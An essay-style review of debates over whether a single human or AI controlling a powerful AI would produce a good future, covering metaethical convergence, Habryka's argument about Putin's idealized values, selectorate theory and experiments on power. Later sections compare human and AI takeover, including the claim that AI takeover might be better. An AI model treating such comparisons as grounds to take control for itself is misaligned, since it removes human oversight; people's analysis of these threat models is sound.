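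People who aren't utilitarians have more to disagree about, such as whether anything matters apart from how well lives go, how much beauty is worth a given amount of suffering, and how quickly the value of extra lives levels off.

Idealization itself leaves some choices open. When two of your values conflict, you could give up either, or decide that consistency isn't so important. You could trust a strong intuition or a simple theory that contradicts it. You could also limit how far reflection may take you from your present views. An antirealist can't say that one of these choices is objectively correct, because doubt about objective correctness in ethics led her to antirealism. Two people who make different choices could therefore end up far apart without either making a mistake in reasoning.

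One reply from defenders of convergence is that everyone is attracted to some experiences and repelled by others, so even antirealists could agree to create the most attractive brain states. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as ones that take them out of their comfort zone. They add that some people seek out hard exercise or sad films while others avoid them.

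Another reply is that goodness might be part of what a good experience feels like. Many people find it hard to imagine being in agony without realizing it. If the goodness of bliss is as plain to whoever feels it as the badness of agony, having the best experiences would help convince people that those experiences are the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this reply has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it. It would also help a controller recognize the best experiences only if she could have them, and they may be possible only for minds very unlike hers.

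Some readers gave a third reply, similar to Soares's, that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this wish would last, since you and the people you now care about might become extraordinarily different. They compare it to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is a stronger objection to a wish to help people who resemble you than to a wish to let everyone live as they choose, which doesn't depend on resemblance.

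If there are as many free parameters as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, having human brains isn't enough to make people agree. Something outside human nature, such as unusually strong arguments for one view, would have to bring them to agreement, and it would probably persuade aliens and AIs too. So they find it less plausible that only humans would converge than that almost no one would, or that many kinds of mind would. Cotton-Barratt also gives human-only convergence a lower probability than either alternative, though he is more hopeful. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting more on the assumption of broad convergence, but mainly because they think a person can do more good if it is true, which doesn't make it more likely.

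### Caligula and the indifferent man

The argument from free parameters assumes that a person can know all the facts, have no conflicts among her values, and still want almost anything. Philosophers test this by imagining people with bizarre but consistent values, whom Street calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". The best known is Allan Gibbard's version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing children and has no other value or belief that gives him a reason to stop.

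Street accepts that this Caligula has a reason to torture. In her view, something is a reason for you if your judgment that it is one holds up when examined in light of your other judgments about reasons, and Caligula's does. Most realists also think he could exist, but say he would be wrong. Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant in basing morality on reason, think no such person is possible. So Street and most realists expect that Caligula would still want to torture after reflecting, and only the Kantians expect reflection to change him.

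Christine Korsgaard makes the best-known Kantian argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains it, she starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. When you decide that something is worth doing, you give it value. She argues that you could do this only if you yourself had value, which comes from your capacity to reason and choose. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires you to value it in them too. A member of the Mafia may be devoted to his role, but he fails as a rational agent because he can't justify what it requires by principles that apply to everyone.

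If this argument worked, it would provide the shared pull toward the same values that convergence needs. Its critics reply that something can be necessary for value without being valuable itself. You need oxygen to enjoy music, but that alone doesn't oblige you to treasure oxygen. Other critics suspect that Korsgaard has assumed the value of humanity from the start. She answers that some principles are part of what it is to reason and act, just as providing shelter is part of what it is to be a house. But the mafioso may not mind failing to be a rational agent in her sense, so long as he gets what he wants. And a controller who did respect everyone's capacity to choose would rule out some terrible futures but leave most of the free parameters unsettled.

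*Objectivity and Truth* summarizes Street's replies to people who find it hard to accept that Caligula has a reason to torture. Hardly any real person could be like him, since his beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony. If we imagined him in full detail, we would probably find his reasons less counterintuitive. His reason to torture isn't a reason for anyone else, so we can still condemn him. We would also be within our rights to stop him, though that would be little help if he controlled the AI.

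Her point that real people aren't so coherent helps defenders of convergence. A real tyrant probably has some values that conflict with his cruelty, and reflection might bring them out. But if he enjoys cruelty and sometimes feels pity, he could also make his values consistent by losing the pity.

Street also discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Most people think this is irrational even if he is consistent. If they are right, reflection might correct more than factual mistakes and contradictions, which would leave fewer values that people could end up with.

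Street argues that the man seems less irrational once we picture him properly. She imagines Indy, who, because of an odd evolutionary history, feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy isn't a real test because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way. A real test would offer him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday. Before the Tuesday suffering began, he would be convinced that it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself. If he chose the moderate suffering, he wouldn't be indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chose the intense suffering, he would seem as irrational as ever.

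That seems a good reply to Street, but it only slightly supports convergence. A person can think harder about an irrational preference and still keep it. The disagreements that matter for a controller are also mostly about pleasure, freedom, God, or how much strangers count, and few of the competing views look as arbitrary as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays.

### How much a small difference costs

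Even if reflection left people only slightly apart, the difference could matter. Yudkowsky has argued that it usually would if an AI pursued the slightly different values with enormous power. An AI with nearly all human values but no equivalent of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in a pleasant simulation. He thinks almost everything of value would be lost in either case.

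Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks why this reasoning shouldn't apply to other humans. Some of his own friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant simulations. If they would still want these things after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards the futures they want would be about as worthless as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith accepts that people may converge enough to avoid this, but calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

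Two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases and differ in extreme ones. The writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both think you should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism, taken to extremes, might favor filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have us spend all our time singing songs of praise. A powerful AI could let the person controlling it take their values to such extremes.

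A simple formula shows how much depends on the rate at which value falls. Let d be the distance between A's idealized values and B's, and suppose that the share of value B retains under A is

R = e^(−kd)

With a gap of d = 0.1, B keeps 90% of the value if k = 1, and less than 1% if k = 50. So people could agree about how far apart two sets of values are and still disagree about whether the gap matters. The formula is another illustration, and it is optimistic in one way, because R can never fall below zero.

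k could be large if B's value depends on many things that all have to go right, so that it behaves like a product. If a small difference in values lowers each of 50 factors by 10%, and the factors multiply, B keeps about half a percent of the total. If the 50 goods add up instead, B loses only 10%. k could also be large if a few ways of using resources are far better than all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely, and that the vast majority of possible experiences produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the very best ones. A controller who aims at slightly the wrong experience would then miss most of the value. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians who split into factions over slightly different kinds of optimal pleasure, each of which regards the others' universe as almost a waste.

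As with Ruthenis's pizza and seafood lovers, k can also be large for people who care about the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie and Bob, who agree that worship is very important but worship different gods. Bob may see no value in a galaxy of temples to Annie's god.

k would be small if B were easily satisfied, for example by a good life for everyone now living, because A could provide that at almost no cost to her other plans. It would also be small if A cared about letting B choose, or didn't push her own values to extremes. With several powerful people, trade might save much of the value even when k was large, but a single controller has nobody she needs to trade with.

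A reply to Yudkowsky by the researcher Katja Grace also supports convergence. She points out that machine-learning systems that imitate photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, even though human faces are arguably fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. The differences that would ruin everything may not be the ones that actually occur. Humans grow up with similar bodies and learn from one another, so perhaps they rarely differ by lacking something essential. However, Carlsmith's friends seem to lack exactly the preferences that Yudkowsky considers essential, which is a reason not to rely on this argument too much.

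Carlsmith also follows the argument to a conclusion he doesn't accept. If every slight difference in values were disastrous, you couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself next year, because you might have read a book or fallen in love and changed a little. Few people think that a slight change in their own values would make the future almost worthless, which is some reason to doubt that k is large for every kind of difference. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. He also allows that people might reflect in ways designed to avoid conclusions that depend on chance events along the way, though he regards this as one more convenient hypothesis.

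He is wary of judging people by what they would do with the whole universe. Humans have never had identical values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power mean they don't find out what their neighbors would do as dictators.

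## The claim that even a ruthless ruler's idealized values would be good enough

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2026, Habryka imagines Putin in charge of the whole universe, with everything he wants, no threat to his rule, and the ability to make himself wiser and learn any fact he likes. Habryka thinks this Putin would probably make a good future, though people often assume he would still do terrible things. Habryka wrote the post quickly and hoped that someone would later make a better case.

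His argument doesn't depend on moral realism or convergence, and he expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values very distant from ours. He denies that the traits people associate with evil spoil a person's reflection so badly that we would do better to extrapolate the values of a random non-human mammal, or of a current AI such as Claude left to develop without human supervision. His examples are the traits of a dictator, a ruthless chief executive and a scammer. His argument therefore only needs R to be above zero for nearly any human controller, and higher than it would be under such an AI.

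The claim also assumes that the ruler has an AI that serves him well and that he uses it to think. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also writes about AI on LessWrong, doubts that Putin would reflect much. Habryka accepts that most worlds with Putin in charge would be "much dumber" than the one he describes, and doesn't defend those. He also allows that people who seize the future by racing recklessly may be an exception. He thinks it might be right to commit to destroying everything rather than let them have it, so that nobody has a reason to race.

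### Why a dictator might make a good future

Putin has friends, as almost all powerful people do, and Habryka supposes he spends most of his days on ordinary concerns. He almost certainly loves some people and wants them to do well, and he finds beauty in many of the same things as everyone else. Habryka expects someone like this to use unlimited resources to create happy beings whose stories would interest a human. They might be copies of the ruler, his descendants, or strange new minds with something human about them. Most people also want children, and want their children to have children, and that alone would eventually fill the cosmos. Habryka thinks much of a dictator's brutality serves to keep him in power, and an all-powerful Putin would no longer have that reason to be brutal.

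He also thinks people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. Every nation seems to regard its rivals' leaders as villains and its own as just. Cruelty probably helps people somewhat in reaching the top of an autocracy, but Habryka thinks competence helps more, so he guesses Putin is at around the 90th percentile of evil. This is reassuring only if people at that percentile are fairly decent. If a fifth of humanity would want something terrible after reflection, Putin would be among them.

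A ruler who wished nobody harm might still cause enormous suffering as a by-product, as people do now by farming animals. Habryka thinks better technology would prevent this, because the ideal source of meat is a mindless mass of muscle and fat cells or, more likely, a factory. He guesses that animals suffer because suffering was useful in evolution, and that a system designed from scratch for some other purpose wouldn't suffer. If the most efficient design did suffer, the ruler would need to care only slightly to choose a different one. He makes a similar point about rulers who want crowds of admirers or countries to conquer. The minds best suited to admiring a ruler, or to losing to one in battle, would probably retain little capacity for suffering.

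Habryka worries more about revenge. He agrees that a ruler torturing his enemies for all eternity would be pretty bad. But revenge would require only the enemies the ruler already had, and even if there were thousands, he could torture them on the old Earth while everyone else in the universe flourished. For the suffering to outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create trillions of new people to torture. Habryka thinks this would take an unusual combination of beliefs about decision theory and about other people's values, and he doubts that anyone fanatical enough to do this could have functioned well enough to hold on to power.

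In the comments, Habryka says his arguments make him over 90% confident about Putin, though he is less sure how common dangerous traits are in general. He puts the probability that Putin has an intrinsic taste for torture at about 3%. Both figures are guesses that he doesn't derive from data.

### Cruelty as an end in itself

Ruthenis thinks plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorizing people gives them a different thrill from being admired. Many also enjoy having some group to whom they are allowed to be cruel. Their ideal world might contain people designed to be treated cruelly, just as a religious zealot's might contain a hell. Better engineering wouldn't remove the suffering, because the ruler would want the suffering itself. Ruthenis isn't sure such wishes would survive reflection, but suspects many people would endorse them. Habryka replies that even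 if cruelty is a normal part of human nature, people might still reliably give it up when they reflect.

Another participant in the discussion thinks Habryka underestimates what a torturer might enjoy about torture. People who love art want new kinds of art, not just the art that already exists. Someone who loves cruelty might likewise want to discover new forms of it, and even to develop new kinds of goodness to ruin. A taste for torture would then grow with the resources available, like any other taste. Habryka agrees that this would be much harder to answer than hatred of particular people. He relies on such tastes being extremely rare, which is where his 3% comes from.

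Someone else suggests that a sadist really wants the feeling he gets from power. If power over others made him feel awful, he would probably stop seeking it, whereas parents keep looking after their children even when it makes them miserable. An AI could therefore give the sadist that feeling without any victims. Habryka rejects this argument, even though it would support his view. He objects that the same reasoning would make nearly every wish a wish for a feeling, and he would be surprised if most people chose to have their brains stimulated instead of getting the things they want.

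His case therefore depends on how kindness and cruelty each grow as a ruler gets more resources.

| | Cruelty levels off | Cruelty keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| **Kindness keeps growing** | A flourishing universe with a few victims, as Habryka expects | Flourishing and torment, both on a vast scale |
| **Kindness levels off** | A small court, with most of the universe unused | Torment on a vast scale, with little to offset it |

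One reader asks why Habryka expects kindness to keep growing when cruelty doesn't. Habryka says a ruler who filled the universe with victims would have to want the full complexity of their suffering. But a ruler who filled it with happy people would presumably have to want the full complexity of their happiness, and Habryka gives no strong reason to think a ruler is more likely to want that. His point about admirers has a similar weakness, because a mind reduced to whatever makes it a good admirer might be unable to enjoy much either. Perhaps his best defense is that people usually want their friends and children to be happy for their own sake, while most cruelty is aimed at someone in particular or useful for something else.

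If both kindness and cruelty keep growing, B's verdict depends on how the ruler divides the universe. Suppose he spends a share s of it on torment and the rest on lives as good as those B would have created. Suppose also that a tormented life uses as many resources as a happy one, and that B thinks it takes w happy lives to make up for one tormented life. Then

R = (1 − s) − ws

which is above zero only if s is less than 1/(1 + w). If w = 1, the ruler could spend almost half the universe on torment before B preferred an empty one. If w = 50, the limit is about 2%.

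### Hatred that is never satisfied

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, thinks that Habryka makes hatred too intellectual. In his view, someone obsessed with Bob would copy him without first asking whether the copy is the same person. Anything to do with Bob makes the hater furious and gives him an urge to hurt Bob more. Once Bob is suffering as much as one mind can, the only thing that still feels like hurting him more is creating another Bob. This brings slight, brief relief, and then the hater needs another. Hatred of a single person could therefore use up as many resources as an artist's love of art.

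Sotala can also imagine someone torturing a trillion Bobs as a joke. Some people have posted flashing images on forums for people with epilepsy, apparently because they found it funny to be as hurtful as possible. A person like that might be drawn to the idea because it is cartoonishly evil and pointless.

Habryka replies that the compulsion sounds like a dysfunctional loop, which few people would endorse on reflection. Sotala agrees that some haters would be glad to be rid of it, and that something like therapy could help them. But others, who see their hatred as part of who they are, would realize that Bob would suffer less without it, and so might lock the hatred in before reflecting further. Fred, the would-be murderer in Yudkowsky's example, loses his hatred under extrapolation because he already hopes to hate nobody, a hope that the haters who worry Sotala don't share.

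Sotala doesn't think the demands of power would keep such people out of office, either. A ruler might control the urge while he was gaining power and give in to it once he felt safe.

### Selfishness and indifference

A ruler could also waste the universe without being especially cruel. Ruthenis imagines a selfish dictator who sees no need for a vast civilization. He stores most of the available resources to prolong his own life and keeps a small court where everyone lives and dies at his whim. There would be about as much terror as flourishing, and very little of either. Suppose he keeps 1,000 contented courtiers and 100 terrified servants. B would be slightly above zero if w = 1 and slightly below zero if w = 20, but compared with a universe of flourishing people, R is practically zero in both cases.

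Habryka answers that nearly everyone wants descendants. That may be true, but wanting grandchildren is different from wanting trillions of people in other galaxies, and a ruler who expects to live forever may feel less need of heirs. Habryka himself can imagine people who would want only to live out their lives in peace and then die. He hopes they would leave the cosmos to someone who cared about it.

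Another participant worries more about indifference than sadism. Even a ruler who wasn't a psychopath could allow suffering if he kept the limited moral concern that most people have now and cared nothing about some group of humans, animals or digital minds. Habryka asks why he would create large numbers of beings he didn't care about. The participant suggests that he might want the food or intelligence they provide, or might love unspoiled nature and fill planets with wild animals, many of which would suffer. A factory could make meat without animals, but it couldn't make a real wilderness if the ruler insisted on one. A tiny amount of compassion would prevent the suffering only if the ruler had to give up almost nothing he wanted.

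AI may also remove one reason rulers look after people. Even dictators now need most of their subjects to be healthy enough to work, but they wouldn't if AI did the work. One participant in the same discussion expects that Putin would still care slightly about ethnic Russians, and that in such a rich world this would be enough to make them fantastically wealthy. The participant wouldn't say the same of every world leader. The example also leaves out everyone who isn't ethnically Russian, and a ruler's slight concern helps people much only if he doesn't want the same resources for something else.

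### How many people would be dangerous?

The May 2026 reply to Habryka that imagines a better-informed Hitler also makes a more general argument. Its author thinks Habryka considers only two possibilities, that everyone would turn out benevolent or that everyone except a few rare monsters would. If monsters are that rare, Putin probably isn't one. But the author guesses, very roughly, that between 5% and 50% of people value others' suffering for its own sake and would go on hurting them even with nothing left to fear.

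Such people may be more common among the powerful, since anyone who won't hurt others misses some chances to gain power. If such people are three times as likely as everyone else to become rulers, they would make up 14% of rulers if they are 5% of the population, and 75% if they are half of it.

The author adds that some people who aren't cruel would still destroy what most of us value. Someone who thinks that death gives life meaning might make everyone mortal. Someone who blames intelligence for the world's misfortunes might abolish it. Others might damage their own minds while trying to improve them, and still control the universe afterward.

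These guesses rest on the view that character reinforces itself. Kind people want to stay kind and might make themselves kinder, while people who care about nobody see no reason to start caring. This resembles the version of the random walk in which each person is drawn toward their own point. It also explains why the author would rather extrapolate a group than one person. The kind members would want to provide for everyone, and the uncaring ones might not object if they were left alone.

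People who discussed the reply mostly thought its estimate was too high. One pointed out that a wish for revenge, even on a whole class of people, needn't grow with the size of the population, and guessed that fewer than 5% of people would want suffering on a vast scale after reflection. Another guessed that, under no pressure, sadism outweighs empathy in about 1% of people and perhaps 10% of those who gain great power. A third doubted that enjoying cruelty helps anyone gain power, just as baseball players have to run but the best players aren't the people who love running. This commenter added that a politician who delights in other people's losses will find it harder to make allies. These figures are guesses, as is the reply's estimate, and they differ enough that a dangerous ruler could be either a remote possibility or the most likely outcome.

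### How heavily suffering weighs

People who agreed about all the probabilities could still disagree about Putin. Suppose B scores the empty future at 0 and B's own choice at 100, and thinks the ruler would produce one of three futures:

- With probability 90%, a flourishing universe that isn't quite to B's taste, which B scores at 60.
- With probability 7%, a small court and an unused universe, which B scores at 0.
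- With probability 3%, as many tormented lives as there would have been happy lives in B's own choice, which B scores at −100w.

The 90% and 3% echo Habryka's guesses, and the other figures are invented. The average value of R is then

0.90 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 0 − 0.03 × w = 0.54 − 0.03w

If B thinks one happy life makes up for one tormented life, then w = 1, the average is 0.51, and B would much prefer the ruler to an empty universe. If B thinks it takes 50 happy lives, the average is −0.96, and B would much prefer the empty universe. The ruler is the same in both cases, and B's preference switches at w = 18.

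Some people in the discussion would set w far higher than 50. One says that torturing a single person for eternity would be worse than having no future. Anyone who agrees would have to reject Habryka's argument, even if he is right about Putin's psychology, because a flourishing universe with Bob in torment on the old Earth would be worse than no future.

Habryka thinks this position is confused. He asks a critic to imagine a life that is wonderful except for a tenth of a second of torture once in 10,000 years. The torture takes up about one part in three trillion of that life, and most people would presumably accept it. If a society resembles a life in this respect, we should also accept a society with one victim among three trillion happy people.

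The critic replies that the comparison depends on three assumptions: that eternal torture is no worse than the same amount of torture split into isolated moments, that the goodness of a life is the sum of the goodness of its moments, and that the goodness of a society is the sum of the goodness of its members' lives. Someone could easily reject the last assumption, since the person in Habryka's example is compensated for the pain by an otherwise wonderful life, while Bob gets nothing. The critic admits that rejecting the assumptions has some unwelcome consequences, but thinks that accepting them does too.

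The verdict also depends on where B sets zero. In an exchange in *Some biases and selection effects in AI risk discourse*, one side holds that nearly all the value at stake lies in getting some utopia instead of extinction, and very little in getting the right one. The other side answers that some people's utopias may be worse than death from someone else's point of view. This can happen even without torture. Suppose a ruler creates a vast number of obedient, mildly contented admirers, and B scores each of their lives at 1. The total is then hugely positive, but if B thinks a life has to score at least 2 to be worth creating, each admirer counts as −1 and the total is hugely negative.

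Extinction and an empty universe may not be equally bad, either, though the formula for R scores both as zero. Another of Habryka's critics would rather have no new paradise than one in which someone suffers the longest torture physically possible, but is less sure when the paradise is for people already alive. Living people have plans that extinction would cut short, and they might reasonably accept some risk of torture for a long and happy future.

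### Compared with an AI's values

Even if B weighs suffering heavily, whether B should prefer a human ruler to an AI with values of its own depends partly on how likely the AI is to create torment. With w = 50, the ruler in the example scores −96 on average. Suppose the AI would probably leave the universe without minds, but has a 4% chance of creating as much torment as the ruler might. The AI then scores −200, so B should prefer the ruler. If the chance is only 1%, the AI scores −50, and B should prefer the AI.

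The AI might also have good values. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Humans often fall far short of those standards, and current AI models are much more patient, honest and selfless than people. Later models may be less nice, because companies will train them more heavily to do economically useful work. Habryka, though, is asking what an AI's values would become if it were left to reflect by itself, and good behavior today may not be much evidence of that.

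The essay also gives a reason to fear AI takeover more than human takeover. We know roughly how much humans vary, but far less about what an AI's values will be. And anyone who takes over the world, human or AI, probably has much worse values than average. Suppose that humans average 0 on a scale of moral decency, with a standard deviation of 1, and that AIs average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 try to take over, those humans average about −1.5 and those AIs about −2.8, even though the typical AI is better than the typical human. A reader of the essay who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where people often discussed the question, reports that several of them thought human takeover was probably better on average.

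Habryka mostly has in mind a ruler who ends up controlling the AI without anyone being particularly at fault. If someone deliberately used it to seize the world, we would know more about his character, and we should be less than 90% confident that his idealized values would be good enough.

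## Whether ruthlessness comes from circumstances or from character

Habryka's optimism about Putin depends partly on why rulers are cruel. If they are cruel because they need to be to stay in office, a controller whose AI had removed every threat would no longer need cruelty. If they are cruel because of who they are, or because ruling has changed them, safety might only leave them freer to be cruel. Habryka thinks the demands of staying in power explain most of the evil in the world, an idea he takes from two political scientists.

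### What it takes to stay in power

In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) assume that leaders do whatever keeps them in power. Every leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support the leader can't do without. Smith puts a US president's coalition at about 35 million voters, and that of Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's ruler, at seven or eight people.

A leader with $1 billion to spend on staying in office could give ten generals $100 million each, which buys a lot of loyalty. Thirty-five million voters would get about $29 each, so the leader would do better to build roads and schools that all of them can use. A leader with a small coalition does best to tax everyone else heavily, pay the coalition well, and never be generous to the public at the coalition's expense. Choosing supporters from a large pool also helps, because they then know how easily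 the leader could replace them.

Robert Mugabe kept paying Zimbabwe's senior army officers through famine and cholera. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma, the military ruler Than Shwe resold foreign aid abroad. His soldiers drove survivors out of the schools and monasteries where they were sheltering, because people who gathered there might organize against him. Julius Caesar, by contrast, as Smith tells it, tried to lighten the burden on ordinary Romans at his friends' expense, and they killed him.

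*Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) applies the theory to Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and ruled the Congo Free State as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium, where he had to work with an elected government, he backed public works to relieve unemployment and a law that kept children under twelve out of paid work. In the Congo he needed only the armed men who enforced his rubber quotas. He paid them low wages plus commission, and they beat, maimed and killed people who fell short, cutting off hands as proof of how many rebels they had killed. As many as ten million people may have died.

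Leopold had the same upbringing and beliefs in both places, so this is good evidence that circumstances matter. But he lived among Belgians and never visited the Congo, and racism may have made him care less about the people there. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was of the same race as his subjects, later ruled the same country in much the same way. The two coalitions also differed less than it sounds, because early in Leopold's reign only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians, about 2%, could vote.

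The case is awkward for Habryka, though. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the ruler of the Congo was closer to the real Leopold, because there Leopold could choose how to govern. Habryka could reply that Leopold still wanted money, and forced labor was how he got it. Someone whose AI could make unlimited rubber would have no reason to cut off anyone's hands. On that view, Leopold's conduct suggests indifference to the Congolese more than enjoyment of their suffering. Indifference does less harm when nobody's labor is worth taking, but it also gives the person controlling the AI no reason to help anyone.

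The theory attributes good behavior, as well as bad, to circumstances. Democratic leaders have to act as if they are civic-minded, according to Bueno de Mesquita, and it is hard to tell whether they are. A very powerful AI would remove both the pressure to act that way and the pressure to be cruel. So we may learn little from the record of either a dictator or a president we admire about how he would treat people he no longer needed.

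A better guide might be what dictators do with money they don't need to stay in power. Members of a small coalition have a lot to lose by defecting, so a dictator can usually keep them loyal without spending his whole budget. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded autocrats. He thinks Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro also wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it, a failing that a good AI adviser might correct. But he thinks most autocrats just loot. He puts Kim Jong-il's fortune at $4 billion, in a country where the average income was under $1,000 a year.

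These are one scholar's impressions, and a dictator might hoard money as insurance against a coup. But the impressions don't suggest that most autocrats have generous plans they will carry out once they are able to.

### Rulers who changed

If insecurity makes rulers cruel, they should become less cruel as they become safer. Sotala, in the discussion of *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, thinks Stalin and the Kims became more brutal and stranger once nobody could check them. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues measured how far dictators had concentrated power in their own hands, and found that repression increases as power becomes more concentrated.

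But a ruler without checks isn't necessarily safe. He may have made more enemies on his way to power, and he may be killed if he loses it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would also expect more repression from a ruler who needs fewer people's support. Some economic evidence fits their view. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu find that economies grow more slowly under one-man dictatorships, partly because those rulers provide fewer public goods, while dictatorships with stronger institutions grow about as fast as democracies.

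Fear alone could make a ruler worse over time. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, model a dictator who knows that if he falls, people will punish him for every wrong they haven't yet forgiven. His stock of past wrongs, S, changes from one period to the next like this:

S(next) = δS + r + χc

Here r is how much he represses people in the current period and c is how much he steals. χ converts theft into an equivalent amount of repression, and δ is the fraction of old wrongs that people still hold against him a period later. The larger S is, the more he has to fear from losing power, so he represses people more, which makes S larger still. Depending on how he starts, he can settle into light or heavy repression.

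As a made-up example, suppose each period is a year, δ is 0.9, and the dictator adds one unit of wrongs a year. S then levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If he then stopped completely, S would still be about 3.5 ten years later, so he would have reason to be afraid long after he had reformed. He might start doing wrong because he doesn't know how much he can get away with and wants to find out.

Mugabe is the main example given of a ruler who got worse. In the 1980s, high-school enrollment in Zimbabwe rose from 2% to 70%, and his efforts at reconciliation put him on a shortlist for the Nobel Peace Prize. Many people also hold him responsible for the killing of a rival's supporters in those years. The Zimbabwean politician Roy Bennett thought Mugabe held on to power mainly because he feared revenge for those killings. By the late 2000s, about a quarter of the population had fled the country.

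If Bennett was right, an AI that made Mugabe safe would have removed his main reason to go on. But Larcom and colleagues show that fear could produce such a change, not that it did. Their model also allows for a dictator who enjoys repression for its own sake. A ruler who grows crueler might fear revenge, but he might also be acting on a taste for cruelty that he used to hide or has acquired in power, and in that case safety might not give him a reason to stop.

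Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in 1981 and began his rule with killings, arrests and torture. He later allowed elections, and in 2000 he stepped down after two terms. His case supports Habryka less than it seems to, because Rawlings became gentler when he faced unrest at home and pressure from abroad, and a controller with a very powerful AI would face neither.

### When means become ends

One participant in the discussion of Habryka's essay thinks that much of what is wrong with the world comes from people who learned to be ruthless for a reason and then came to value ruthlessness itself, just as a miser may start saving because he fears poverty and end up loving the money. Such people would defend their ruthlessness even after it had stopped being useful.

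Another participant doubts that a ruler's skill can be separated from his cruelty. Getting to the top requires preventing rivals from uniting against you, and on this view Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a coup, and he would have been a different person without it. The participant expects that if Putin no longer had to watch his subordinates, he would find the freedom disorienting and perhaps painful, as an anxious person might find a first silent meditation retreat.

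Habryka answers that ordinary moral reflection works against habits like these. People get bored, they imagine how their lives might have gone differently, and they try not to let accidents decide what they value. That seems right about someone who sees his ruthlessness as an accident, but someone who is proud of it may think it is the best thing about him. One participant knows people who won scholarships through interviews that selected for "leadership potential". None of them needs to be ruthless to survive, but the participant says they love crushing other people's wills and boast of being "cold-blooded killers" in business and amateur sports.

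### Experiments on power and money

Psychologists have tested whether power itself changes people. In 1972, David Kipnis asked 28 MBA students to supervise a simulated task, and told half of them they could use various institutional powers to motivate their subordinate. According to MacLellan's pilot study, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), almost all the students with these powers used them, and having them greatly affected how the students rated their own performance and their subordinate's. But the sample was tiny, and using a power the experimenter has just told you about is weak evidence of corruption.

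Later work suggests that the effect depends on who has the power. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment to study the role of moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. They expected feeling powerful to make people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. In both studies, people with a strong moral identity were less likely to act in their own interest when they felt powerful.

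If this result holds up, power brings out a person's character more than it corrupts it. That would be reassuring about some controllers and worrying about others. But the result only concerns selfishness. A religious or political fanatic may think of himself as deeply moral, and might unselfishly use his power to force his morality on everyone else.

Many experiments in this field ask people to remember a time when they had power, or show them words connected with it, instead of giving them any, and then see whether they behave differently. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies. In the first two, neither kind of prompt made people feel significantly more powerful or care significantly less about their reputations. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, by Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, offers a partial explanation. In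 four experiments, the effects of remembering power shrank or reversed when people had difficulty thinking of an example. These failures count against the method more than against the idea that power changes people, since a prompt that doesn't make anyone feel powerful can't test that idea.

Experiments with real money are somewhat closer to the controller's situation. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, gave some leaders more followers than others, and some more options for dividing money between themselves and their followers. A controller would have the most of both. But leaders in an experiment take money because it is useful outside the laboratory, so their selfishness may not carry over to someone who already has everything money can buy. They also give up their power when the session ends, and the experimenters can see how they used it.

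Wealth is closer to abundance than anything in a laboratory. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn, which suggests that abundance alone doesn't make people very generous. However, people who become billionaires may be unusually fond of money, and many still compete with one another. Lottery winners avoid the first problem, since they are chosen by chance from among the people who buy tickets. But lottery winners and billionaires are both still subject to the law, so even a perfect study of rich people wouldn't show what they would do if no one could punish them.

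### Who ends up in control

Even if power changed nobody, the people who get it might not be typical. In the Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson warns that anyone who seizes control of the world probably has worse values than average. He expects such a person to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). He also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to hurt others out of sadism or revenge.

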